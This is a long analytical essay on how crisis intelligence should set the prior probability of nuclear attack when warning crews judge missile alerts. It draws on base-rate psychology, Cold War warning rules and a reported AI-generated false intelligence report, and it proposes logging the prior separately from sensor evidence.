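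There are also almost no outcomes against which to score forecasts of nuclear attack. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, and Japan did not know they existed, so the threat of them could not have made it surrender before they were used. Since then, their use has been even remotely plausible in only a handful of crises.

Suppose, generously, that there had been ten comparable crises and none had led to an attack. That record would have a 90% chance if each crisis carried a 1% risk and a 35% chance if each carried a 10% risk, so it favours the lower figure by a factor of only 2.6. Ruling out a 10% risk with 95% confidence would take 29 crises without an attack, and ruling out a 1% risk would take about 300. Near misses could add some data, but someone would have to judge how close each one came to an attack.

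Hellman, who applies engineers' methods of risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, argues that even an estimate accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude can help. This is reasonable for judging whether deterrence is acceptably safe over the long run, but such an estimate is much less useful in an alert. An error of two orders of magnitude covers priors from 0.1% to 10% over the 30 days, and so posteriors from 13% to 94%.

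### When the intelligence is wrong

Even good forecasters will go wrong if they start from false information, and sometimes the facts of a threat are disputed from the beginning. After the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, President Trump said that the United States had stopped what could have become a nuclear war. But Nautilus Institute's *How to assess nuclear threats in the twenty first century* cites Indian and Pakistani analysts who concluded that neither side had made a nuclear threat or perceived one from the other.

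*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) revealed a more dangerous error, which occurred in spring 2026 during the US war with Iran. A report circulating across the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the underlying intelligence and called off the interception.

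Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the error came from an AI chatbot. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which apparently made them look like conventional analysis.

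CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was really carrying. Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, adds that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A defence official declined to discuss the episode, citing operational security. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the report affected missile warning or that anyone attached a probability to it, but the prior for a missile alert would depend on the same kind of report.

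How much a report changes the prior should depend on how often such reports are wrong. Suppose advisers receive a report that the adversary in the running example is preparing to attack. They would expect such a report 80% of the time if the adversary were preparing and 1% of the time if it were bluffing, a likelihood ratio of 80. The report raises the probability of preparation from 20% to 95%, and the average chance of attack from 10% to 40%. If mistakes by analysts or their software would produce the same report in 10% of bluffs, the ratio is only 8, and the chance of attack should rise only to 29%.

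If three agencies each pass on the same report in their own words, advisers may mistake the copies for independent confirmation. Counting the report's likelihood ratio of 8 three times gives a combined ratio of 512 and a 99% probability that the adversary is preparing to attack, when a single report justifies 67%. Asking more advisers won't help if they have all read the same report.

A false report may also do more lasting damage than a false alert. Officers can usually resolve an alert within the flight time of a missile, but a mistaken prior affects how they interpret every alert until someone corrects it. In the ship's case, officials had time to trace the claim to its source. They would not have that time with warheads possibly half an hour away, so whoever sets the prior needs to check where a report came from before using it to change the prior.

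## How well people adjust to a changed base rate

Once advisers agree on a prior, the people who judge an alert still have to give that prior the right weight. Psychologists have studied this skill since the 1960s. In most of their experiments, people who learn that an event has become more or less common adjust their judgements in the right direction but not by enough. In some experiments, they adjust in the wrong direction.

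### Weighing a base rate against evidence

*Evidencing How Experience and Problem Format Affect Probabilistic Reasoning Through Interaction Analysis* describes a task used in much of the early research. One bag holds 70 red and 30 blue poker chips, and another holds 30 red and 70 blue. The experimenter tosses a coin to choose a bag and draws chips from it, and participants estimate the probability that the chosen bag is the mostly red one. If 8 of 12 drawn chips are red, the likelihood ratio is about 30 and the correct answer is 97%.

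The psychologist Ward Edwards, in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), concluded that people update in an orderly way but too little, which he called conservatism. They needed two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should have. Someone who updated at that rate would answer between 66% and 84% in the running example. Phillips and Edwards, in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (1966), found that conservatism did not depend on the prior and was weaker when each observation carried less information. It may therefore be worst for very strong evidence, such as the alert in the example.

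Experiments in the 1970s found what looks like the opposite error, base-rate neglect. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) describes the cab problem as a classic demonstration. In a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. The correct probability that it was blue is 41%, but the most common answer is 80%, which ignores how rare blue cabs are.

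The two errors can occur together. *Gambling habits and Probability Judgements in a Bayesian Task Environment* measured how much weight participants gave to each part of Bayes' rule. The correct weight is 1 for both the log prior odds and the log likelihood ratio, but participants gave them only 0.32 and 0.30. Someone who applied those weights to the alert in the running example would put the probability of attack at about 30% in the ordinary year (correct: 11%) and 67% in the crisis (correct: 94%). Laboratory base rates are much less extreme, so these figures illustrate the error but do not predict its size.

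In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), participants changed their estimates by about the same number of percentage points regardless of the base rate. But the alert should raise the probability of attack by 11 points in the ordinary year and by 92 in the crisis.

People also differ in the errors they make. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) found that the most common error was giving too much weight to new evidence, followed by base-rate neglect, while a few participants relied too heavily on the base rate. Correcting everyone's estimates for the average person's error would therefore make some estimates worse.

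### Moving the criterion

Many experiments ask people whether an item is a target, yes or no, instead of asking for a probability. Signal detection theory describes these decisions with two quantities. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence from targets and from non-targets, in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence a person requires before answering yes. When targets become rarer, the criterion should rise, but sensitivity need not change.

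*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives a formula for the best criterion. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, it reduces to:

best criterion = ln(share of non-targets ÷ share of targets) ÷ sensitivity

With a sensitivity of 2 and targets in half of the trials, the best criterion is 0, the midpoint between the averages for targets and non-targets, and the observer misses 16% of targets. If targets fall to 10% of trials, the best criterion rises to 1.1. The observer then misses 54% of targets but raises false alarms on 2% of non-targets. An observer who moved the criterion half as far would miss 33% of targets and raise false alarms on 6% of non-targets.

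People move their decision criterion too little. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* tested about 200 people in each of several conditions, giving them cues about which answer was more probable or paid more. They moved their criteria in the right direction, but not far enough in any condition. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* compared 75 people with and without autism, and both groups fell further short when the images were fainter, which is when the base rate should count most.

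### Missing rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching images often miss targets that rarely appear, a pattern researchers now call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

The effect also occurs in real work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed far fewer cancers than radiologists had missed during normal screening. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study by Mitroff and Biggs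 that used a baggage-screening game with much rarer targets than most experiments include. The table also includes a laboratory search task from *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

| Study | Searchers | Missed when more common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | Laboratory volunteers | 7% (targets in 50% of trials) | 30% (1% of trials) |
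| *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* | 141 participants | About 40% (50% of trials) | About 60% (10% of trials) |
| Evans and colleagues | Radiologists | 12% (50% of cases) | 30% (clinical practice) |
| Mitroff and Biggs | Game players | 8% (items appearing over 1% of the time) | 73% (under 0.15% of the time) |

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion), but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not reliably change. The average rise in the criterion was very large, at 1.8 times the standard deviation between people. Effects were larger in smaller studies, so publication bias may have inflated this average. Professionals and novices did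 not clearly differ.

The ideal observer above, which minimises the total number of errors, misses more than half of the targets at 10% prevalence, so a high miss rate does not show that people overreact to rarity. Evans and colleagues note that caution about reporting very rare events is usually wise. It can be wise in missile warning too, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a launch report to be false in 1983. This caution becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, or when people keep a peacetime criterion in a crisis.

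Some misses have simpler causes, such as haste or drifting attention. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people answer faster when targets are rare, and can correct many of their misses if given the chance. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) linked misses to drifting attention in 60 people who searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence.

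### When a category widens

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction. They showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of a purple-to-blue range fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not. The same happened when 48 people judged whether faces were threatening, and when others judged whether research proposals were ethical.

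In another of the experiments, with 22 students, some saw the share of blue dots rise from 6% to 50%, and they came to count fewer shades as blue. Bayes' rule implies that they should have counted more, because an ambiguous item is more likely to be a target when targets are common. Warning officers who behaved like these students would become less willing to call an ambiguous track an attack as attacks became more probable.

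The shift appeared in a study of 39 students even though the researchers warned those affected that blue dots would become rarer. In a study of 91 students, asking some of them to stay consistent did not help either. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent students made the estimated shift about 30% smaller.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed that feedback could determine the direction of the shift. They analysed 51 people who judged similar dots online while the share of blue ones fell from 50% to 10%. Participants called fewer ambiguous dots blue when they got feedback after each answer, as in the low-prevalence effect, and more when they got none. In a pilot experiment, the shift was 1.2 standard deviations with feedback and 0.6 without. For a second experiment, they recruited 48 people to judge rounded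 and bumpy shapes. Those who started with feedback stayed cautious after it stopped and did not widen their category.

Newer experiments on practical tasks have mostly found no widening. Caruso and colleagues review studies of road hazards and of cancerous blood cells in which withholding feedback removed the low-prevalence effect but did not reliably reverse it. A study of skin lesions found weak widening.

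### Learning a base rate and being told one

Officers on attack warning duty often find out that an event was harmless, but no US crew has ever had a nuclear attack confirmed. At the 1979 rate, a year would bring 78 confirmations that an event was harmless. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people become so cautious about reporting a target because of a long run of confirmed "no target" answers. In their analysis, feedback after every trial increased the criterion shift by about one standard deviation. Crews can therefore learn the base rate of an ordinary year from experience, but they cannot learn from the six or so harmless events of a 30-day crisis that the rate has changed.

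People may learn slowly even from informative feedback. In an experiment reported in *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024), most participants began by neglecting the base rate. An earlier version of the paper described their learning as slow and partial after 200 rounds. The researchers attribute the slow learning to a wrong mental model, which made participants confident in their first answers, so they paid little attention to the results. The neglect disappeared when participants saw a summary of the feedback so far.

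A crew can learn the base rate of a crisis only by being told. *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning* notes that people often underuse base rates presented as written summaries and respond better to ones they experience directly. Telling people still has some effect. The cues in the signal-detection experiment shifted people's criteria, though by less than the base rate warranted, and Caruso and colleagues cite a study in which small differences in the initial instructions greatly changed how people searched without feedback.

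### What helps

The wording of a base rate affects how well people adjust to it. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* recommends counts of cases instead of probabilities. For the running example, a briefer could tell officers that 1,000 ordinary years would produce about 88 alerts this strong, 10 of them real, while 1,000 crises would produce about 106, 100 of them real. Officers could then compare the two situations without multiplying odds.

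Practice with artificial targets also helps. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to find a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, either scattered through the task or in one block, helped students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In the scattered version, every added display contained a T, which raised the share of displays with a target to 25%. Later experiments suggested that the method worked because targets seemed more common, and that it mainly helped with targets resembling the artificial ones.

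Airports already use a version of this method, projecting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. Missile-warning crews would have to practise in a simulator, since simulated attack data in a live computer caused the false alert of November 1979. Practice would make attacks seem more common to a crew whether or not the danger had grown, and it might not help with an unfamiliar type of attack.

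Payoffs have a more limited effect. Phillips and Edwards found that participants learned more when their answers earned payoffs, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect. But in the signal-detection experiment with about 200 people per condition, participants also adjusted too little to rewards. No exercise can reproduce the consequences of missing a nuclear attack or responding to a false alarm.

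Another remedy is to leave the arithmetic to a computer. In the 1960s Edwards's group, working under a US Air Force contract, studied systems in which people judge the strength of each piece of evidence and a machine combines the judgements using Bayes' rule. This works only if people leave the base rate out of their judgements. Suppose a crew applies the ordinary year's prior to the running example's alert without saying so, and reports an 11% probability of attack. A program that treated the odds in that report as a likelihood ratio and combined them with the crisis prior would give 0.2% instead of the correct 94%.

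### From laboratories to warning crews

None of these experiments tested a missile-warning crew. But radiologists, airport screeners and students all adapt their criterion to the base rate they are used to, so this is the finding most likely to apply to a crew. Training alone is therefore unlikely to make a crew adjust fully when a crisis begins.

The miss rates are much less transferable. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2 to 5% of trials, whereas attacks make up about 0.013% of events in the running example's ordinary year. Most participants also searched still images alone, whereas in missile warning, software and sensors pick out possible launches before officers discuss them. Officers' misses should therefore depend less on ending a search too early and more on how much evidence they require before believing an alert. The closest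 evidence for officers who watch a changing display is *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, in which people missed the rarer of two targets more often.

Teamwork may help, but the evidence is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. If two people each missed 30% of targets independently, they would both miss the same target 9% of the time. But officers who have watched the same years of harmless events share an expectation that events will be harmless, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

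A checklist could require each officer to record a judgement of the sensor evidence before hearing the others, and then look up the current prior. That would address both the shared expectation and the risk of counting the base rate twice, though these experiments did not test it. It would also work only if someone had updated the prior when the crisis began.

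## Choosing who sets the prior

Someone has to change the prior when a crisis begins and change it back afterwards. The crew can use their own judgement to allow for the crisis while the detector reports as usual. The detector's software can change the prior, so that the probability the crew sees already allows for the crisis. A third option is for political and intelligence authorities to state a prior that everyone who evaluates an alert applies openly.

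| | Crew adjusts by judgement | Model adjusts its output | Authorities state a prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Knows the sensors and their recent faults, but sees little of the intelligence | Has only what its data feeds contain | Have the most intelligence, but know little about the sensors |
| Speed | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate if they have stated it beforehand, slow if they have not |
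| Accountability | Leaves no record of the prior | Developers choose the method, often without users knowing it | A named person answers for the figure |
| Consistency | Varies between crews and shifts | Same inputs give the same output | Every crew uses one figure until someone revises it |
| Exposure to pressure | Superiors' expectations and fear of blame | Assumptions and inputs that others supply | Political interest in a high or low figure |

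### Leaving the adjustment to the crew

A crew knows things that distant officials don't. Air & Space Forces Magazine described how, during the Cold War, the director of NORAD's command centre contacted sensor sites around the world and quickly told the other command posts whether a launch threatened North America. Someone who has just spoken to the radar operators may know that a computer was malfunctioning an hour ago.

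Soviet experience suggests this kind of judgement can work. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, found that crews considered their warning systems unreliable and expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis. Both beliefs helped them dismiss false alarms. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert, and all but one recognised the error.

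The one division that obeyed shows that relying on judgement makes the response depend on who is on duty. In the running example's 30-day crisis, two shifts that privately put the chance of attack at 1% and 10% would judge the same alert 61% and 94% likely to be real. Unless the crews write down their priors, nobody can tell afterwards whether they disagreed about the sensors or about the adversary.

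Crews also see little of the intelligence that should determine the prior. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed how US intelligence agencies had handled Soviet fears of a surprise attack in the early 1980s. According to the declassified review, now at the National Archives, the agencies accepted in a 1988 estimate that those fears were real, but they put this finding in a tightly controlled annex. In a more widely read estimate from the same year, they repeated their earlier doubts. Because the finding did not reach most policymakers, it is very unlikely to have reached duty officers.

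A good outcome doesn't prove that the person responsible was well informed. During Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, Leonard Perroots, learned that Soviet air forces had raised their alert status. He recommended that US forces not do the same. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later considered this recommendation fortunate, but noted that he had made it in ignorance.

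Discretion can also weaken safeguards in a crisis. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined a partly redacted instruction that US Strategic Command issued in 2011. In peacetime, crews who warn of missiles in regional wars must take two separate actions to release a message, which prevents accidental releases. In a crisis, the site commander may allow a single action, which removes a check when the crew most expects an attack.

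### Letting the model adjust its own output

Software would apply Bayes' rule the same way at any hour, without the tendency to adjust too little that psychologists have found in people. But it could not estimate the new prior from a few days of warning events, so it would have to rely on intelligence reports and other signs of the adversary's intentions.

*What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) gives two reasons to doubt an AI model's assessment of a nuclear crisis. There is little data from nuclear crises, so a model trained on other crises may miss or misread the signals. It is also hard to reconstruct how a neural network reached its conclusion, and operators may have no time to challenge it.

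The KGB, the Soviet security service, used a much simpler computer model to score the danger of attack. It was part of a programme called RYAN or VRYAN, an acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The programme also required KGB officers in the United States to look for evidence of an imminent attack. The board's review gives the fullest description of the model. The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began to use it in 1979, after reportedly telling the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, that it could not assess the balance of power without one.

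The model combined 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly chosen from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied classified economic figures. The Politburo reportedly received the results monthly.

The result was a score for Soviet power on a scale that set US power at 100. The KGB's experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60, though they preferred 70. They regarded 40 as the critical threshold. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

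That score measured relative Soviet power, not the probability of attack. The KGB assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so a decline in relative Soviet power counted as a growing danger whatever the US government intended. The model may have been right about the military balance. From US simulations that approximated it, the board concluded that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their wartime objectives required. But to turn a score of 45 into a prior, someone would have had to decide how probable an attack was at that score, with no past attacks on which to base the estimate.

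It is unclear how much the model influenced Soviet leaders. The board found no sign that the Politburo had tied it to military plans. An article released by the CIA argues that the leaders wanted RYAN's data to give them strategic warning so that they could strike first. The National Security Archive (2015), the research institute that obtained the board's review, reported that policymakers and historians have disagreed vehemently about the whole war scare.

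RYAN also shows how a model can reinforce its users' fears. According to the 1988 US estimate, political leaders' concern created the demand for RYAN's intelligence, and the model's results may then have added to the urgency at KGB headquarters. The board suspected that Soviet leaders found a computer model particularly credible because almost all of them had trained as engineers. They could easily have mistaken the score for independent evidence of a danger that the model's designers had assumed from the start.

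### Letting authorities state the prior

Officials who receive intelligence from every agency usually know more about an adversary than a warning crew does. They can also set the prior before an alert occurs. A missile attack leaves only minutes for a decision, but most crises build over days, which gives officials time to revise the prior in advance. This approach is weakest against an attack without a preceding crisis, because nobody has had a reason to revise the prior.

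Higher authorities have changed the rules for interpreting warnings before. After the second false alert of June 1980, on 6 June, the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued new procedures on 12 June and again on 27 June. According to a declassified command history published by the National Security Archive, the procedures forbade commanders to raise the readiness of their forces in response to threat data unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. They changed the evidence commanders needed, not the prior. Six days was quick for a change of procedure, but the same delay in updating the prior would leave crews using the wrong one for a fifth of a 30-day crisis.

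The main objection to letting political officials set the prior is that they often have reasons to want a particular number. A government may prefer a high figure if it wants support for a military build-up, and a low one if it wants to avoid provoking the other side. Podvig warns that secrecy and mistrust leave judgements about an opponent's motives open to political manipulation. This can happen without an order. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model of an intelligence analyst, the decision to warn depends partly on the preferences the analyst perceives.

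Officials can also be sincerely wrong. The board judged that US estimates of Soviet intentions in 1984 were more confident than the limited intelligence justified. US officials admitted that they couldn't match secret US military activity with Soviet moves that might have been responses to it. Officials who don't know what their own forces are doing may mistake a defensive reaction for preparation to attack.

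The board proposed presenting several scenarios instead of a single forecast. For the war scare, these could have included a Soviet propaganda campaign, a power struggle in which exaggerating the US threat was useful, and a real fear of a US first strike. Analysts would give each scenario rough odds, such as "two to one", and separately assess the danger of wrongly rejecting it.

Keeping those two judgements apart would also help prevent officials from inflating a prior for missile warning. An official who believes the chance of attack is 1% may be tempted to say 10% because missing an attack would be catastrophic. The harm from a missed attack is a good reason to act at a lower probability, but it doesn't make an attack more likely. If the people who decide on a response also allow for that harm, it will count twice.

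Stating priors openly does not remove political pressure, but it makes the pressure easier to detect. If an official raises a stated prior tenfold in a day, others can ask what new intelligence justified the change, which they can't do when the prior exists only in a duty officer's head or a program's settings.

### Crisis rules at NORAD and in the Soviet Union

Both superpowers had rules for using strategic warning, though neither is known to have expressed the warning as a probability. The account of NORAD's rules comes from Blair's *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), which is based on discussions with US and Russian experts. Barrett and colleagues quote its main points in their appendix.

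According to Blair, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis, strategic intelligence was already positive, so a positive indication from either the satellites or the radars was enough. Blair warned that a single false alarm during heightened tension could have convinced NORAD that a Soviet attack had begun.

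Barrett and colleagues compare strategic intelligence in this rule to a Bayesian prior. The comparison shows what is reasonable about the rule, since weaker sensor evidence can justify the same conclusion when the prior is higher. It also shows why equal weights are a poor approximation. Suppose that satellites and radars each provide a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and err independently. In the running example, the three ways of reaching high confidence would have very different chances of error:

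| Positive indications | Prior odds | Probability of attack | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and radar, ordinary year | 1 to 7,800 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| One sensor type, crisis with a 10% chance of attack | 1 to 64 | 94% | 6% |
| One sensor type, crisis with a 1% chance of attack | 1 to 641 | 61% | 39% |

A rule that records strategic warning only as positive or not can't distinguish the last two cases. It also leaves out a comparison between sensors, which Hart and Goldwater considered critical to evaluating ambiguous data.

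The rule for lost sensors was more dangerous. Blair reported that NORAD had come to worry about sabotage and jamming, so in a crisis it treated the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as a positive indication of attack. Combined with strategic warning, that could have produced high confidence in an attack even if no sensor had detected a missile.

An outage is much weaker evidence than this rule implies. Suppose that half of all attacks would begin with the loss of a sensor, and that the 30-day crisis also brings one unexplained outage from another cause. If the chance of attack is 10%, the expected number of outages from an attack is 0.05, compared with one from other causes, so the probability that an outage signals an attack is about 5%. A conventional war would lower it further. Carnegie Endowment (2018) warned that new technology is making non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command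 and warning systems more likely. If such attacks raised the number of other outages to ten, the probability would be 0.5%.

NORAD's reasoning about outages also counted the crisis twice. Strategic warning was one of the two indications, and it was also the reason for treating an ambiguous outage as the other. A crisis can justify interpreting an outage differently if, for example, the adversary is known to have sent saboteurs, but the prior should already account for the general level of tension.

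It is not publicly known whether these rules remain in force. The 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed still relies on confirmation by satellites and radar, but officials redacted parts of it before release. Crisis rules may also have had less scrutiny than peacetime rules. Blair and Steinbruner argued in *The Effects of Warning on Strategic Stability* (1991) that governments had applied modern safety standards to peacetime nuclear operations but not to advanced crises.

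The Soviet Union used strategic warning mainly to prepare its forces and command system. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Podvig, describes the probable response if leaders feared a nuclear strike. They could order a high alert, in which mobile missiles dispersed, submarines left port and the command system moved from regular duty to combat mode. The supreme commander could then issue a preliminary command based on an analysis of the situation, without any signal from the warning system. This command connected the links needed to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything.

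A launch order also required a "missile attack" signal. Satellites normally detected the launches and radars confirmed them. Because the satellites did not cover every launch area, radars alone could produce the signal, but the criteria could then be stricter and the tracking time longer. Podvig adds that after the preliminary command, the General Staff would typically have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before any launch order.

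Under these rules, a crisis could bring the system closer to launching, but it could not replace sensor evidence, whereas at NORAD it did. Barrett and colleagues infer that satellites might not have the same confirming role in a crisis. The chapter itself makes the narrower point that a satellite signal may matter less for activating the command system if a crisis has already activated it.

The requirement for a signal protected against mistakes, not against a deliberate first strike. If the supreme commander and the defence minister had decided to strike first, they would have ordered the central command post to generate the signal manually. According to the chapter, almost no information about the Russian command system is public, and Russian doctrine envisages a possible first strike if an enemy attacks key parts of the warning or command systems. Since 2020, the doctrine has also allowed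 nuclear use if Russia receives reliable data about a missile launch. Podvig thinks the basic procedures have probably stayed the same.

High alert had another drawback, because the other side could see it and might take it as preparation for an attack. The chapter gives this as the reason the order would probably have had to come from the supreme commander. Officials can change a prior more safely because they can do it in secret, without moving any submarines.

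### Counting the crisis twice

The crisis should enter the calculation once:

posterior odds = ordinary prior odds × increase due to the crisis × likelihood ratio of the sensor data

In the running example, the crisis raises the prior odds of an attack about 120-fold, so the posterior odds given the alert are about 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If two people or programs each apply the increase without knowing about the other, the odds become about 1,900 to 1, a probability of 99.95%, and the apparent chance of a false alarm falls from 6% to 0.05%.

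At 94%, leaders might still wait for another radar to report. At 99.95%, waiting would seem pointless. The error is even larger for weak evidence:

| Likelihood ratio of the sensor data | Ordinary year | Crisis counted once | Crisis counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 65% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 13% | 95% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 61% | 99.5% |
| 999 | 11% | 94% | 99.95% |

Sensor data with a likelihood ratio of 1 provide no evidence for or against an attack, but counting the crisis twice would make an event with such data look more likely than not to be an attack.

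All three arrangements allow this error, particularly when a warning system mixes them. The software may raise its output because of the crisis, and then a crew that has read the news may raise it again. Hayes says the staff who correlate missile events give NORAD's commander recommendations based on "all source information". If that includes the intelligence behind an official prior, the commander may receive the same warning twice, once through the prior and once through the recommendation.

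The Pentagon's planned *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* would combine sensor data with intelligence reports, and could hide the error inside a single confidence score. Peck reported that the software is also meant to look for relationships between its sources and predict threatening behaviour. Nothing public indicates that it will be used for nuclear warning, but a similar system built for that purpose would face the following problem.

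Suppose the software reads reports that an adversary is preparing for war. When the sensors then detect a possible launch, the software takes those reports into account and gives a score of 94%. An officer who knows that the developers trained the software on peacetime data assumes that the score reflects a peacetime prior, and adjusts it for the crisis. The officer's arithmetic is correct, but the result of 99.95% is too high because it counts the crisis twice.

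Subtracting the log-odds of the old prior cannot isolate the sensor evidence, because the prior built into the score changes with every intelligence report the software reads. To recover the strength of that evidence, the officer would need a second score for the same event, calculated without those reports.

The mistake might also happen without an officer. The Defense Innovation Unit's request includes fast machine-to-machine connections that can drive automated command-and-control workflows, according to Peck. A program at the receiving end could adjust the score using its own crisis prior, and people would see only the final figure.

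US warning systems already guard against simpler kinds of duplication. Sensor messages travel over a fast path and a slower, more survivable one, and Hayes explains that the receiving computer deletes the second copy. If a crew in the regional warning system reports one missile under two track numbers, it must cancel one. These checks match messages and tracks, so they can't identify an intelligence report once software has turned it into part of a score.

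Developers could test for the problem by replaying a sensor recording twice, once with calm intelligence reports and once with alarming ones. If the number labelled as sensor evidence is higher with the alarming reports, it probably includes the effect of the crisis. The exception is a report that changes what the sensor data mean, such as notice of an exercise with many test launches.

### Reporting the evidence and the prior separately

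To prevent double counting, the detector can report only a likelihood ratio, while a named authority sets the prior probability of attack. For the running example's alert, the detector would report a ratio of 999 in both an ordinary year and a crisis. Software would combine this ratio with the current prior and display the ratio, the prior and the posterior.

The prior for each event depends on both the chance of attack and the expected number of harmless events, so it needs input from two groups. Intelligence officials are best placed to estimate the chance of attack, and the warning centre knows how many harmless events to expect. An official asked directly for the probability that the next event is an attack would have to guess the number of harmless events.

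The likelihood ratio depends partly on the crisis, because extra harmless launches that resemble an attack would lower it. The warning centre should therefore record the mix of harmless events it assumes, and revise the ratio when that mix changes, but not just because an attack has become more likely.

Most presidents can't be expected to multiply odds during an alert, so the display can instead give the posterior under several stated priors. For this alert, the posterior would be 13%, 61% or 94% if the prior chance of attack over the 30 days were 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The display could also give the break-even prior, about 0.64%, above which the alert is more likely to be real than false. Leaders who can't choose between 1% and 10% may still agree that the prior is above 0.64%.

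If the display shows several posteriors, people may pick the one that supports what they already want to do. It should therefore mark which prior is in force, who set it and when. Anyone who prefers another row would then have to explain why the official figure is wrong. It is useful to have that argument before an alert, but dangerous to start it during one.

A useful log entry would include the percentage, the kind of attack and period it covers, and the intelligence reports it relies on. A reviewer could then check whether any of those reports are also on the detector's list of inputs. The entry should also list developments that would change the estimate, as the board recommended for intelligence estimates in general. The board quoted an earlier review of failed estimates, which found that early judgements tend to persist after the evidence has changed.

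A review date would counter that tendency, but the system should not return to the peacetime prior automatically when the date passes. In the running example, an automatic return would cut the alert's posterior from 94% to 11% because an official missed the review. It is safer to keep the current prior, mark it as overdue for review and notify the person responsible.

Crews would keep an important role. An officer who knows that a radar has been producing false tracks all morning has reason to lower the likelihood ratio, and should be able to record that correction separately from the prior. An officer who thinks war is unlikely should send that opinion to whoever sets the prior. This division uses the crew's knowledge of the sensors without letting each shift choose its own prior probability that the adversary will attack.

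The arrangement would also need a deputy to set the prior if the responsible authority is unreachable or dead. The US has a precedent in attack assessment, which, according to Hayes, passes to the commander of Strategic Command if the responsible command cannot provide it. The deputy would start from the last logged figure and the reasons for it, and would have to log any change in the same way.

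## Setting probability thresholds for alert measures and launch

The probability of attack needed to justify a step depends on how much harm the step would do if the alert were false, and how much harm would come from not taking it if the attack were real. A posterior probability of 94% may be enough to start bomber engines but not to launch missiles, because launching would do far more harm if the alert were false.

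### The threshold formula

Leaders who receive an alert can make two mistakes: acting when there is no attack, and failing to act when there is one. The expected loss from a choice is the harm it would do if it were a mistake, multiplied by the probability that it is one. If p is the posterior probability of attack, then:

expected loss from acting = (1 − p) × loss from acting on a false alarm

expected loss from not acting = p × loss from not acting in a real attack

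Acting has the lower expected loss when:

**p ÷ (1 − p) > R, which is the same as p > R ÷ (R + 1)**

R is the loss from acting on a false alarm divided by the loss from not acting in a real attack. Each loss is how much worse the outcome is after the wrong choice than after the right one in the same circumstances. Many people would die in a real attack whatever leaders did, so the loss from not acting includes only the deaths that acting would have prevented.

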